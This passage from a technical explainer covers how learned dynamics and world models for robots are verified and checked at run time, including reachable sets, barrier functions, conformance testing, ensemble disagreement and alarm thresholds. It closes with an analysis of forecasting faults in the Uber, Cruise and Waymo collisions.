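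To bound a rollout, the program encloses the network's possible outputs after one step in a set, uses that set as the inputs to the next step, and repeats. It can still handle only small networks. Shen and Chou tested it over 10 steps on a dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 units. Those layers have about 18,000 weights between them, whereas even the modest video generators in the bouncing-ball experiments had 310 million parameters. The program was about 100 times faster than the existing tool, but its sets were slightly looser. The network had random weights, so the test measured only speed and tightness.

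The number of quantities in the state matters as well. Shen and Chou also computed reachable sets for a simulated swarm of six drones, whose state has 72 quantities, over 100 steps covering two seconds. The sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the range found in 100,000 simulations, and took 0.2 seconds to compute. An arm with ten joints was harder. Even after they split the starting set into 512 parts, the computed range for the hand's horizontal position was about 1.5 times as wide as the range estimated from simulations.

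Longer forecasts remain difficult to bound tightly. For a drone under a neural controller, the typical set grew from 1.9 to 18.6 times the sampled volume when the forecast became five times longer. Those figures exclude the 42% of trajectories for which the program returned an infinite set. Splitting reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%. The ratios were lower, at 1.3 and 1.9, for a learned step-by-step model of the drone.

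Networks are easier to verify if they are trained for it. Shen and Chou added a penalty for large reachable sets to the usual prediction error, which made the sets much tighter and the predictions only slightly less accurate. The risk is that this penalty rewards a model for damping out small differences. If the real rope does catch on the slot, a smoother model is less accurate, even though it is easier to verify.

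Their planner used these sets to push a T-shaped block around a forbidden area. In simulation, it performed about as well as an ordinary planner when disturbances were small and better when they were large. It also ran on a real Kuka arm, making about ten plans a second, though they describe the hardware test as qualitative. They say contact remains a challenge for the method.

### Barrier functions

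The swelling comes from following the set for many steps. A *barrier function* avoids this by proving something about a single step that then holds for all of them. It assigns a number B to every state and has to meet three conditions:

- B is zero or less in every starting state.
- B is greater than zero in every forbidden state.
- If B is zero or less now, it is still zero or less after one step, whatever the allowed disturbance.

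A system that starts with B at or below zero can therefore never reach a forbidden state, however long it runs. For the cup, the braking formula supplies a suitable function:

$$B(x,v) = x + \frac{v^2}{2\mu_{\min}g} - 0.08$$

Here x is the distance covered in metres and μ_min = 0.25 is the lowest allowed friction. The first two terms add up to the furthest point that the cup could reach from its present state. At the start B is at most 0.062 − 0.08, which is negative. Beyond the edge x exceeds 0.08, so B is positive. While the cup slides on a surface with friction μ, its speed falls at a rate of μg, and B changes at a rate of

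$$\frac{dB}{dt} = v - \frac{v}{\mu_{\min}g}\,\mu g = v\left(1 - \frac{\mu}{\mu_{\min}}\right) \le 0$$

We can prove without computing a rollout that the cup stays on the table as long as the friction coefficient never drops below 0.25, even if it varies across the wood.

Finding B is the difficult part. For a learned dynamics model, engineers can train a second network to serve as the barrier function and use a verifier to check the three conditions. When the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, they add that state to the training data and try again. Li and colleagues describe this procedure for several kinds of proof, including proofs that a system settles at a target. The check covers only one step, but it has to succeed everywhere in the region, and the number of parts of the region to examine can grow very quickly with the number of quantities in the state.

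### The proof is about the model

If someone spills water and μ falls to 0.15, the fastest cup slides 10.3 cm and drops off the table. The mathematics was correct, but the real table's friction was outside the stated range. The problem is worse with a learned model, because a verifier can prove that a network never predicts a fall even if its predictions about falls are wrong. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics.

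This objection can't be removed, but engineers can test the model against the real system. In *conformance testing*, they run the system many times, compute the model's reachable set for each run, and check that every measurement falls inside. They then look for the smallest uncertainties that still keep every measurement inside, since larger ones would make the sets useless for planning. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) does this for robots that touch things. Its model has a separate linear law for each phase of the task and rules for switching between them.

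Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three levels of agreement:

- *Reachset conformance*: at every moment, the real output is inside the model's reachable set.
- *Trace conformance*: the model can reproduce each complete sequence of outputs.
- *Simulation conformance*: the model can reproduce the sequence of internal states as well.

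Their pendulum example shows the difference between the first two levels. A pendulum hangs at rest until a single disturbance moves it a distance a to the left or right, where it stays for the next step. The reachable set contains both positions at both moments, so a run that goes from left to right would pass at the first level, although no single disturbance could produce it. The first level is enough to prove that a cup never goes over the edge, but a claim about the order of events, such as that the gripper never opens before the cup has stopped, requires the second.

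*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that engineers can check conformance for the runs they have measured but can't prove it in general. Lützow and colleagues add a bound on the probability that the model covers a new run, without assuming any particular distribution of errors. The bound applies only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the measured ones. In tests on two simulated systems and an industrial robot, they report that their models covered unseen runs more reliably than the alternatives, with predicted sets of similar or smaller size.

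A simple law usually needs a larger disturbance set to pass such a test. The engineer subtracts the law's one-step prediction from each measured next state and chooses a set that contains all the differences. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) did this for a drone whose model left out the extra lift close to the ground. The missing effect showed up almost entirely as a disturbance to vertical speed, as expected for lift. The disturbance set limits how large the missing effect can be but, unlike a learned correction, doesn't predict it.

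That can make the reachable set much larger than necessary. For the car whose brakes engage half a second late, with μ = 0.7, the formula predicts a loss of 0.69 m/s every tenth of a second, but the car loses no speed in the first five tenths. A disturbance set that is the same at every step must therefore allow for a car that loses no speed in any step. The reachable set then includes a car that never brakes, so no stopping distance can be proved. The engineer would do better to include the delay in the law.

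### Planning against bad but plausible outcomes

All of this requires someone to write down a range for friction, a starting position or a measured error. A latent world model has no number for friction. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, look for a replacement. Their main example is a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may work or flip the egg, depending on how oily the spatula is, which the robot can't see.

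Their method, LUCID, uses the fact that the world model predicts a range of next latent states. If the oil varied in the training runs, its effect should be part of that range. LUCID lets an adversary replace the predicted distribution with a worse one, within two limits. The new distribution must be close to the original by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and a separate detector must accept the resulting states as similar to the training data. Seo and Bajcsy use conformal prediction to set both limits, scoring each held-out run by its worst step.

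One network then learns to choose the most harmful allowed disturbance while another learns the actions that best withstand it. The result is a safety value for every latent state z:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \min_{f \in F} \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim f}\,[V(z')]\Big\}$$

where ℓ(z) is negative if z already counts as a failure, a is the robot's action, and F is the set of allowed distributions. A positive V means that the robot should still be able to avoid failure, even if the adversary does its worst. This is a form of *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which works backwards from the forbidden states to find those from which failure is unavoidable.

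The first test of LUCID used a simulated car that drives at 1 m/s and has to avoid a circle. The model learned only from images. In one version, the steering randomly reversed, so trying to turn away from the circle might turn the car towards it, and the best way to avoid it was to drive straight. In the other, the car drifted by up to 0.3 m/s in each direction. The car's state has three quantities, and the correct answers could be computed on a grid with 50 values for each. An equally fine grid for a drone with 12 quantities would need over 10²⁰ cells. The table shows how often each method called an unsafe state safe ("missed") or a safe state unsafe ("false alarms").

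| Method | Missed, reversed steering | False alarms, reversed steering | Missed, drift | False alarms, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 13.0% | 0.6% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Worst of 10 sampled predictions | 2.6% | 5.7% | 1.7% | 16.2% |
| LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| LUCID, KL limit halved | 13.6% | 1.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| LUCID, KL limit doubled | 2.2% | 12.6% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
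| LUCID, no similarity detector | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 75.9% |

The last three rows show that the results depend heavily on the limits. Without the detector, the adversary can generate outcomes that no real car could produce, and most of the safe states in the drift test look dangerous. With the calibrated limits, LUCID had the best balance overall, and its safety policy led to the fewest failures when it controlled the car. But LUCID still missed 6.6% of the unsafe states in the drift test, whereas a proper over-approximation would miss none.

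In the next test, a simulated arm tilted one block so that another would slide off it onto a third. The mass, friction and bounciness of the sliding block varied. For one of the policies tested, failures fell from 54% to 19% and successes rose from 44% to 73% when LUCID could override the policy's actions. A safety filter based on average predictions made almost no difference.

Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful human demonstrations, each under 20 different physical settings. LUCID raised the number of demonstrations that avoided failure in all 20 settings from 10 without a filter to 77. But the overall success rate barely changed, from 33% to 34%. Most of the prevented failures became runs that ended with the task unfinished, which may still be preferable for a robot near people.

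In tests with different spatula surfaces, the safety filter reduced the failure rate of a real Franka arm serving eggs from 44% to 13%. In a second test, the robot's policy proposed eight short sequences of movements, and LUCID chose the one with the best outcome under the adversary. The success rate rose from 35% to 70%, though with only 20 trials per method. The calibration used 50 runs, which can't support a coverage level above about 98% under the conformal prediction formula.

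The paper proves that the exact safety value never overestimates safety if the real latent dynamics are always within the allowed set and the latent state contains everything needed to predict the next one. Calibration makes the first condition likely only on average, and only for runs like the recorded ones. The networks also only approximate the exact value. The adversary faces soft penalties instead of firm limits, and it may fail to find the worst case. That failure makes a forecast look too safe, whereas a verifier's mistakes make it look too dangerous. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge these limits and add that the adversary can't find outcomes the world model never learned to represent. For example, LUCID won't plan for an egg sticking to the spatula if that never happened in training.

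### What each kind of predictor allows

A law-based predictor is the easiest kind to prove things about, because its assumptions are measurable physical quantities. A hybrid can be almost as easy if its designer caps the learned correction. Suppose the correction can change the predicted speed by at most 1 cm/s per step. A proof for the law alone that allows for a disturbance of that size then holds whatever the network outputs, so nobody has to verify the network. The same proof applies to the real system if measurements show that the law's real error also stays within the cap. Without a cap, the verifier has to bound the correction as it would any other network.

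| Predictor | What a proof can cover | What needs measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit law | All states and parameters in the stated ranges, sometimes for unlimited time | Whether the ranges are right and the disturbance set covers what the law omits |
| Law with a capped correction | The same, with the cap as an extra disturbance | Whether the law's real error stays within the cap |
| Small network with physical inputs | Limits on the network's forecasts, mostly over short rollouts | Whether the one-step error stays below ε throughout the region |
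| World model that works from images | Little about physical outcomes at present | Whether new runs resemble the recorded ones, and how often the search misses real dangers |

Explicit assumptions are also easier to check before the robot acts. The proof for the cup assumes a friction coefficient of at least 0.25, which means that a sliding cup must slow down by at least 2.5 m/s every second. Before the real push, the robot can nudge the cup gently, well away from the edge, and measure how quickly it slows.

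## Checking a single forecast at the moment of use

A test nudge takes a second or two, and a robot often has less time than that between receiving a forecast and acting on it. It can instead run four faster checks, starting with the one that takes the least computation, and stop checking at the first alarm. It can check the forecast against physical limits, then run a detector for unfamiliar inputs, then measure disagreement within an ensemble, and finally compare the forecast with a second one from a physics model.

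### Physical limits

Suppose a cup sliding at 0.5 m/s is about to hit an identical cup head-on. The predictor forecasts that the first cup will stop dead and the second will move off at 0.6 m/s. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, give two formulas that expose the mistake. They wrote them for generated videos of car crashes, but the formulas also work for cups:

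$$J_p = \frac{\lVert p^+ - p^-\rVert}{\sum_i m_i \lVert v_i^-\rVert}, \qquad J_E = \max\left(0,\; \frac{E^+ - E^-}{E^-}\right)$$

Here p is the total momentum (mass times velocity, added up over the objects), E is the total kinetic energy, and the minus and plus signs mean before and after the impact. J_p should be close to zero because friction has almost no time to act during an impact. J_E should be zero because a collision can turn kinetic energy into heat or dents but can't add to it. The cups have equal masses, which cancel, so momentum rises by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.6, and energy by 44%, from 0.5² to 0.6². The forecast is therefore impossible.

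Many wrong forecasts pass both tests. After the impact, the second cup can move at any speed from 0.25 m/s, if the cups move off together, to 0.5 m/s, if the impact loses no kinetic energy. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, it then slides between 1.1 and 4.2 cm. If the table's edge is 3 cm away, staying on the table and falling off are both physically possible, so a forecast of either passes. *MiraBench* (2026) therefore scores a robot's world model separately on whether its videos are physically possible and on whether they show failure when the action should fail.

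Some limits take even less arithmetic. An object can't travel further than its top speed multiplied by the time, and two solid objects can't overlap. *LIMMT* (2026) uses checks like these to filter recordings of human movement before a humanoid robot trains on them. It discards any recording in which a joint would exceed the robot's speed limit by more than 0.05 radians per second, and it marks recordings down if the body floats or sinks into the floor. *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a racing car whose program applies a speed limit before it runs its world model. On a bend of radius R, a car can go no faster than √(aR), where a is the largest sideways acceleration that its tyres allow. For a = 6.9 m/s² and R = 50 m, that is 18.6 m/s. The program slows down any candidate path that breaks the limit, so that the world model doesn't simulate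 impossible manoeuvres.

*WorldPhy* (2026) lists typical physics violations in generated robot videos, such as an object that rises while the gripper holds nothing, moves before the gripper touches it, or hovers without support. If the predictor outputs positions, a program can detect each of these by comparing a few numbers. If it outputs video, other software must first find the objects and estimate their distances. That software is usually learned too, and its errors can hide a violation or produce a false one.

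Small measurement errors can also cause false alarms. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checked generated vehicle paths for sideways jerk, which is how quickly the sideways acceleration changes. In one of six scenarios, 76.6% of generated paths stayed within the limit, compared with 98.3% of the training paths. The paper attributes the lower rate partly to scarce training data and partly to small errors in speed becoming large errors in jerk. Only about 84% of the training paths for that scenario passed all the checks, so an engineer should test the tolerances on recorded runs first.

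If there is time for another rollout, the robot can change one condition and run the forecast again. *PhysCodeGym* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulations that AI coding agents had written to reproduce real videos. One test switched off contact between balls to see whether the second ball still moved. Some simulations passed the ordinary physical checks but failed these tests. In the two-cup case, the program could move the second cup aside in the input. If the first cup still stops in the same place, the forecast doesn't depend on the collision.

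### Unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares the current scene with the training data. In a simple version, the engineer stores a short list of numbers from inside the predictor for each training image. When a new image arrives, the program measures the distance from its list to the nearest stored lists and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a limit. The engineer can set the limit so that, for example, 5% of familiar images held back from training exceed it.

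This check should catch a rubber mat if all the training pushes were on bare wood. It misses a film of water that the camera can't see, and it also misses errors that the predictor makes in familiar scenes. A new tablecloth may trigger it even if the cup slides just as before.

Other detectors learn to recognise signs of failure. *FARM* (2026) reduces the internal state of a robot's world model to 32 numbers each time the robot replans, and calculates a risk score from them. It also describes ContactGuard, which uses a world model to predict harmful contacts before the robot moves. *Foresight* (2026) trains its detector on runs labelled only as successes or failures, and uses conformal prediction to limit false alarms. That limit holds only if the calibration runs match the conditions of use. The large world model in *Foresight* may also be too slow for fast-moving robots. A detector trained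 on past failures may miss new kinds of failure.

Hidden changes often show up in forecast errors. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which a world model keeps predicting the robot's next few states. The method compares these predictions with what then happens and flags a change when the average error passes a threshold. A wet table that looks dry would probably set off the alarm after the first push, which is too late to help with the first cup but in time for the second.

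### Disagreement within an ensemble

Networks trained from different random starting weights can fit the same data about equally well and still give different answers where the data don't determine the answer. Large disagreement is therefore a useful warning about an unusual speed or a rare combination of conditions. But comparing the networks doesn't reveal an error they have all learned. Five networks trained on the same dry-road stops will all forecast about 29 m for a stop from 20 m/s on a wet road that looks dry, although the car needs 58 m.

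Singh found with the four-legged robot that disagreement can rank forecasts well by their error and still greatly underestimate that error. Some of the good ranking is expected because disagreement and error both tend to grow with forecast length, so Singh also tried ranking the errors by the number of steps alone. Disagreement did better at every forecast length from eight steps on.

The disagreement understated the errors by more as the forecast got longer. For one standard deviation to contain 68% of the errors, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step, by 31 after 100 steps (two seconds) and by 42 after 368 steps. The five predictors were also far from independent, since they shared 89% of their parameters. In Singh's experiments, five fully separate networks did better than five with a shared core. At 100 steps, with each predictor continuing from its own forecasts,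 one standard deviation contained 60% of the errors for the separate networks and 46% for the shared design. This comparison used only four test runs.

An engineer therefore shouldn't tell the robot to act whenever the predictors agree to within 1 cm, because the real error may be many times larger. She should use recorded runs to find the level of disagreement above which too many forecasts were wrong. She needs a separate level for each forecast length, and new ones whenever she retrains the predictor. If she multiplies the disagreement by a correction factor to estimate the error in centimetres, she may still underestimate large errors. After Singh rescaled the 100-step forecasts, two standard deviations contained 84% of the errors instead of the expected 95%. The study covers one robot with one gait and didn't test how these mistakes would affect the robot's behaviour.

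### A second forecast from a physics model

The robot can also compare a learned forecast with one calculated from a physical law. For a stop from 30 m/s, the straight line through two records gave a stopping distance of 51.0 m, and the braking formula gave 65.5 m. The 14.5 m gap is a clear warning that an ensemble of straight lines fitted to the same records would not have produced.

The two forecasts can still share an error. If the learned predictor was trained only on dry roads and the formula uses the friction of a dry road, both give 29 m on the wet road. The second forecast therefore needs its own inputs as well as its own method, for example a friction estimate from wheel slip instead of the camera. Suppose each forecast is badly wrong in 10% of cases. Both are then badly wrong in 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but this can rise to as much as 10% if the errors have the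 same cause.

A gap between the forecasts doesn't show which of them is wrong. With soft objects, the physics model is often the one at fault, as with the spring-mass teddy bear, so a robot that handled such objects would get many false alarms. One cautious rule is to carry out only actions that are safe under both forecasts. Checking with a braking formula takes almost no computation, but a physics engine needs a 3D model of the scene and time to run.

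### Choosing a threshold

A lower alarm threshold catches more wrong forecasts but also rejects more good ones. The table shows this with invented numbers for 1,000 forecasts, 50 of them badly wrong. The alarm goes off when an ensemble's disagreement exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold (invented) | Wrong forecasts caught | Wrong forecasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 48 | 2 | 380 |
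| 3 mm | 42 | 8 | 95 |
| 10 mm | 25 | 25 | 10 |

Suppose each alarm slows the robot down, losing 5 seconds, and each missed error takes 100 seconds to sweep up. The total time lost is 2,340 seconds at 1 mm, 1,485 at 3 mm and 2,675 at 10 mm, so 3 mm is the best of these thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 3 mm to 1 mm prevents six missed errors but adds 291 alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed error is worse than losing about 240 seconds, as it surely is when the cup holds hot coffee and someone is sitting nearby.

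At 3 mm, only 10% of good forecasts set off an alarm, but about seven in ten alarms are false because good forecasts are so much more common than bad ones. Running several checks adds more false alarms. If four checks each reject 5% of good forecasts, together they may reject up to 20%. A second check is worth the extra false alarms only if it catches errors that the first one misses.

### What to do after an alarm

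If a forecast breaks a physical law, the robot should discard it. The other alarms only mean that the forecast may be wrong, and the robot has several options.

A system can reduce the uncertainty in its forecast by moving more slowly. If the friction coefficient could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35, a cup released at 0.5 m/s slides between 3.6 and 8.5 cm. At half the speed it slides between 0.9 and 2.1 cm, so both the distance and the uncertainty shrink by a factor of four.

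The robot can gather information, for example by taking a second camera view or gently nudging the cup. If the nudge shows that the friction coefficient is between 0.25 and 0.31, the robot can keep the original speed and expect the cup to slide 4.1 to 5.1 cm.

The robot can hand over to a simpler controller that has been proved safe, for instance with reachable sets, but it must switch early enough. Suppose the gripper is pushing a cup at 0.4 m/s, and the simpler controller lets go. With a friction coefficient of at least 0.25, the cup slides up to 3.3 cm after release. If the switch takes 0.05 seconds, the cup also moves 2 cm before release. The robot must therefore start switching at least 5.3 cm from the edge, even if the learned forecast still looks good.

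Finally, it can ask a person. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that decides whether to act, ask a question or request physical help. In one task, a robot arm puts a cup into one of two bins, marked "clean" and "dirty". The decision takes five steps.

1. The robot's policy proposes ten sequences of movements.
2. A world model predicts what the cameras would see after each one.
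3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words.
4. Another vision-language model estimates how likely each description is to be what the user wants. "None of the above" is also an option.
5. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a shortlist that should contain every suitable option in at least 85% of cases.

If the shortlist contains a single action, the robot carries it out. If it has several entries, the robot asks the user which one is right. If it contains only "none of the above", a person guides the arm, and the system later trains on the correction.

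The model in step 4 tends to be overconfident. For example, a user might ask for a block to go into the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposals might use the right-hand hole. If prompted to choose directly, the model strongly favours that hole and doesn't account for the chance that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list the user's possible intentions first, then judge the options under each.

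They tested the cup task with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. The table combines the two sets.

| System | Succeeded | Rightly asked for help | Acted and failed | Asked for help needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar system without calibration | 26 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Calibrated system | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Calibrated system after training on corrections | 34 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Calibration cut failed actions from ten to three. After further training, the robot succeeded more often but stopped asking for help and failed six times. With 40 trials, the rise in failures could be chance, but it is a good reason to recheck the false-alarm and missed-error rates after every update.

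With the calibrated system, people had to guide the arm for about 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 16% when disagreement within an ensemble of policies triggered the requests for help. The comparison somewhat favours the calibrated system, because a question to the user counted as only one step of help. Policies can disagree about the movement even when all their plans would work, because there are several good ways to grasp a cup. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also warns that a policy's actions may vary greatly from one moment to the next, which makes failures harder to detect.

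Yuan and colleagues assume that the world model's predictions always come true and are described correctly, which is a serious gap for a robot that relies on forecasts. If the world model shows the cup in the right bin when the real gripper would miss the cup, the system may choose that action with confidence. The checks on the forecast itself therefore have to come first. The system also queries large models at each stage of a task, so it suits decisions between movements better than split-second decisions.

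### Correcting the next forecast

After the robot has acted, it knows how wrong the forecast was, and it may be able to use that error. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) explains how with a boat that chooses a heading while an unseen current pushes it. Suppose the boat's world model predicts that heading north will take it 10 m north, but it ends up 10 m north and 3 m east. The current has apparently carried it 3 m east. If the model predicts 10 m west for a westward heading, the boat would probably have ended up 7 m west. In symbols,

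$$\hat z(a') = z_{\text{observed}} + \mu(a') - \mu(a)$$

where μ(a) is the forecast for the action taken and μ(a′) the forecast for the alternative. This is the forecast for the alternative plus the error of the last forecast. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the general procedure as inferring the hidden circumstances, changing the action, and predicting again under the same circumstances. The boat's calculation is simpler because it needs only the current's effect, not the current itself.

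The method works when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. Over a short time h, each changes the boat's state by an amount proportional to h. They affect each other only because each moves the boat to a place where the other may act differently, and this interaction is proportional to h². In four simulated environments, the correction raised the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. A predictor that used the exact simulator but had no information about the disturbance that had occurred explained about 50%.

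These figures measure how well the method reconstructs what would have happened in the same event. The next event may bring a different disturbance. Let each forecast error be b + n, where b is a lasting part and n is a random part with variance σ² that changes every time. Without a correction, the mean squared error is b² + σ². Subtracting the previous error removes b but brings in the previous random part:

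$$(b + n_{t+1}) - (b + n_t) = n_{t+1} - n_t$$

The mean squared error is now 2σ², so the correction helps only if b² is larger than σ². Using the average of the last m errors is safer because it reduces the mean squared error to σ²(1 + 1/m).

The experiments fit this reasoning. When a simulated fault lasted for three consecutive moves, the correction raised planning success from 4–25% to 11–51%. When the disturbance changed at every move, the correction changed success by anywhere from −4 to +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, it lowered success by 4 to 15 points.

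A lasting error can also change with the action. On the wet road, the forecast is 7.3 m too short at 10 m/s and 29 m too short at 20 m/s. *Counterfactual World Models* lists braking on ice among the cases where its method fails, because the ice changes how strongly the brakes work instead of adding a separate force. In a simulated robot hand with a similar fault, the correction reduced the explained variation from about 41% to 11% or less. The correction also failed for a pushed block that might not touch the pusher.

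If an engineer using an explicit law doesn't know why her forecast of how far a cup will slide is wrong, she can push the cup at two different speeds on the same table. If both forecasts are wrong by the same distance, she can add that distance to the next one. If the error grows with the square of the speed, she should refit the friction, which corrects the forecast at both speeds.

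## Road vehicles: three wrong forecasts and what must be shown before release

Official reports on three collisions, one in 2018 and two in 2023, describe how self-driving cars wrongly predicted the movement of another road user. A pedestrian died in the first, and the other two were minor. In all three cases, the fault was in how the software made its forecast.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian crossing the road

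On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 45 mph and hit her at 39 mph. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives this timeline.

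| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stays still or drives along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane |
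| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its way |

The software forecast an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. For a vehicle, the usual goal was to follow its lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it expected the object to stay still. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as a new object with no history of movement.

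No forecast in the table predicts that the woman would walk across the road. The software could have predicted this from her speed only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. It also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk.

The main fault was in the link between the pattern-based classifier and the physical prediction. A classifier that learns from examples will sometimes change an object's label, especially for an unusual sight such as a person pushing a bicycle at night. When the label changed, the software erased the object's past positions, even though extrapolating from them is simple physics and doesn't require knowing what the object is.

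A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact might have been just early enough to stop the car. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the car would need 42 m to stop, 25.7 m while the braking built up to its limit and 16.3 m after that. Based on the recorded speeds and distances, the car was about 46 m from the point of impact at 2.5 seconds, but only about 20 m away at 1.2 seconds, when the software detected the emergency. The software then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do to prevent hard braking after false alarms.

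The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to consider crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with a later version of the software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts had become reliable in general, because Uber knew about this case when it made the repair.

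The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could have served as an independent check. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar interfered with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber solved the interference problem and left Volvo's system on.

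### San Francisco, 2023: a bus with its front hidden

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Robot Report gives the impact speed as about 10 mph.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains the error. The car detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down, but the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

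The software correctly assumed that the two sections move together, but its estimate of their state was wrong. It guessed the speed of the front section, while the car's sensors could observe the rear section directly. If the rear is slowing down, the front must be slowing down too, so the software should have used the observation to correct the guess, but it used the guess to override the observation.

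Cruise released the faulty code on 12 January, ten weeks before the collision, and updated all 300 affected driving systems two days after the collision. According to the recall report, the update prevents the same scenario from recurring, but the report doesn't describe what Cruise changed. The update may have corrected the general problem of relying on a prediction over an observation, or only its effect on articulated vehicles.

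### Phoenix, 2023: a pickup truck towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards. The tow truck drove straight along the centre turn lane, but the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right, where a Waymo car coming up behind hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) says that both cars made contact at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) adds that neither car was carrying passengers.

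According to Waymo, the software incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck. Neither document gives the predicted path, but the recall report describes an unusual physical condition: the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were at a large steering angle.

Some geometry shows why this matters. Let ψ be the angle between the towed vehicle and the tow truck, v the speed, L the distance from the hitch to the towed vehicle's wheels on the road, and δ the steering angle of those wheels. If the tow truck drives straight and the wheels roll without slipping,

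$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\frac{v}{L\cos\delta}\,\sin(\psi-\delta)$$

With straight wheels, δ is zero and the towed vehicle swings into line behind the truck. If L is 3.5 m, about 6% of a small initial angle remains after 10 m of travel. But if the wheels are steered at 20°, the vehicle settles at 20° to the truck. Its wheels then roll straight down the road, about 1.2 m to one side of the hitch.

If the predictor assumed that every towed vehicle swings into line, it would have forecast that the pickup would soon move over towards the turn lane. It may instead have forecast that the pickup would move in the direction its body was pointing. Either forecast could have come from a written rule or from training examples, since towed vehicles rarely travel like this one. The public reports don't show whether the fault was in a physical assumption or a learned pattern.

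Waymo began updating the software on 20 December and finished on 12 January. The recall covered 444 driving systems. As in the Cruise case, the company doesn't explain how the new software forecasts differently. The second collision also shows a risk of running the same predictor across a fleet. If one car makes a mistake, the next car is likely to make it too, unless the company can warn the fleet within minutes.

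In May 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles after an empty robotaxi hit a car in Las Vegas. The software had wrongly predicted the movement of a car approaching from a driveway. Waymo's recall that month had a different cause, collisions with stationary barriers such as gates and chains.

### Which checks could have exposed the faults

The official reports don't say which advance checks would have found these errors, so the following is analysis. Checking against physical limits alone would not have been enough to find any of the three errors, because all three forecasts were physically possible. A person can stand still, a bus can keep moving, and a towed vehicle can swing into line.

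Before the Tempe crash, Uber could have run a simple test on its software by taking a recording of a moving object and changing the object's label halfway through, leaving its positions the same. If the forecast switched from moving to standing still, the software had a serious fault. This test didn't require a recording of an accident. Comparing forecasts with ordinary recordings could also have revealed the fault, but only if the engineers looked separately at the moments just after a label changed. Most objects keep the same label most of the time, so an average over all forecasts could easily have hidden the problem.

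The Cruise fault occurred only when the car detected both sections of the bus, lost sight of the front one, and the bus then slowed down close ahead, all within a few seconds. Training or testing separately on articulated buses and on hidden objects would not have covered this combination. A simulated test could have covered it if someone had thought to combine the conditions.

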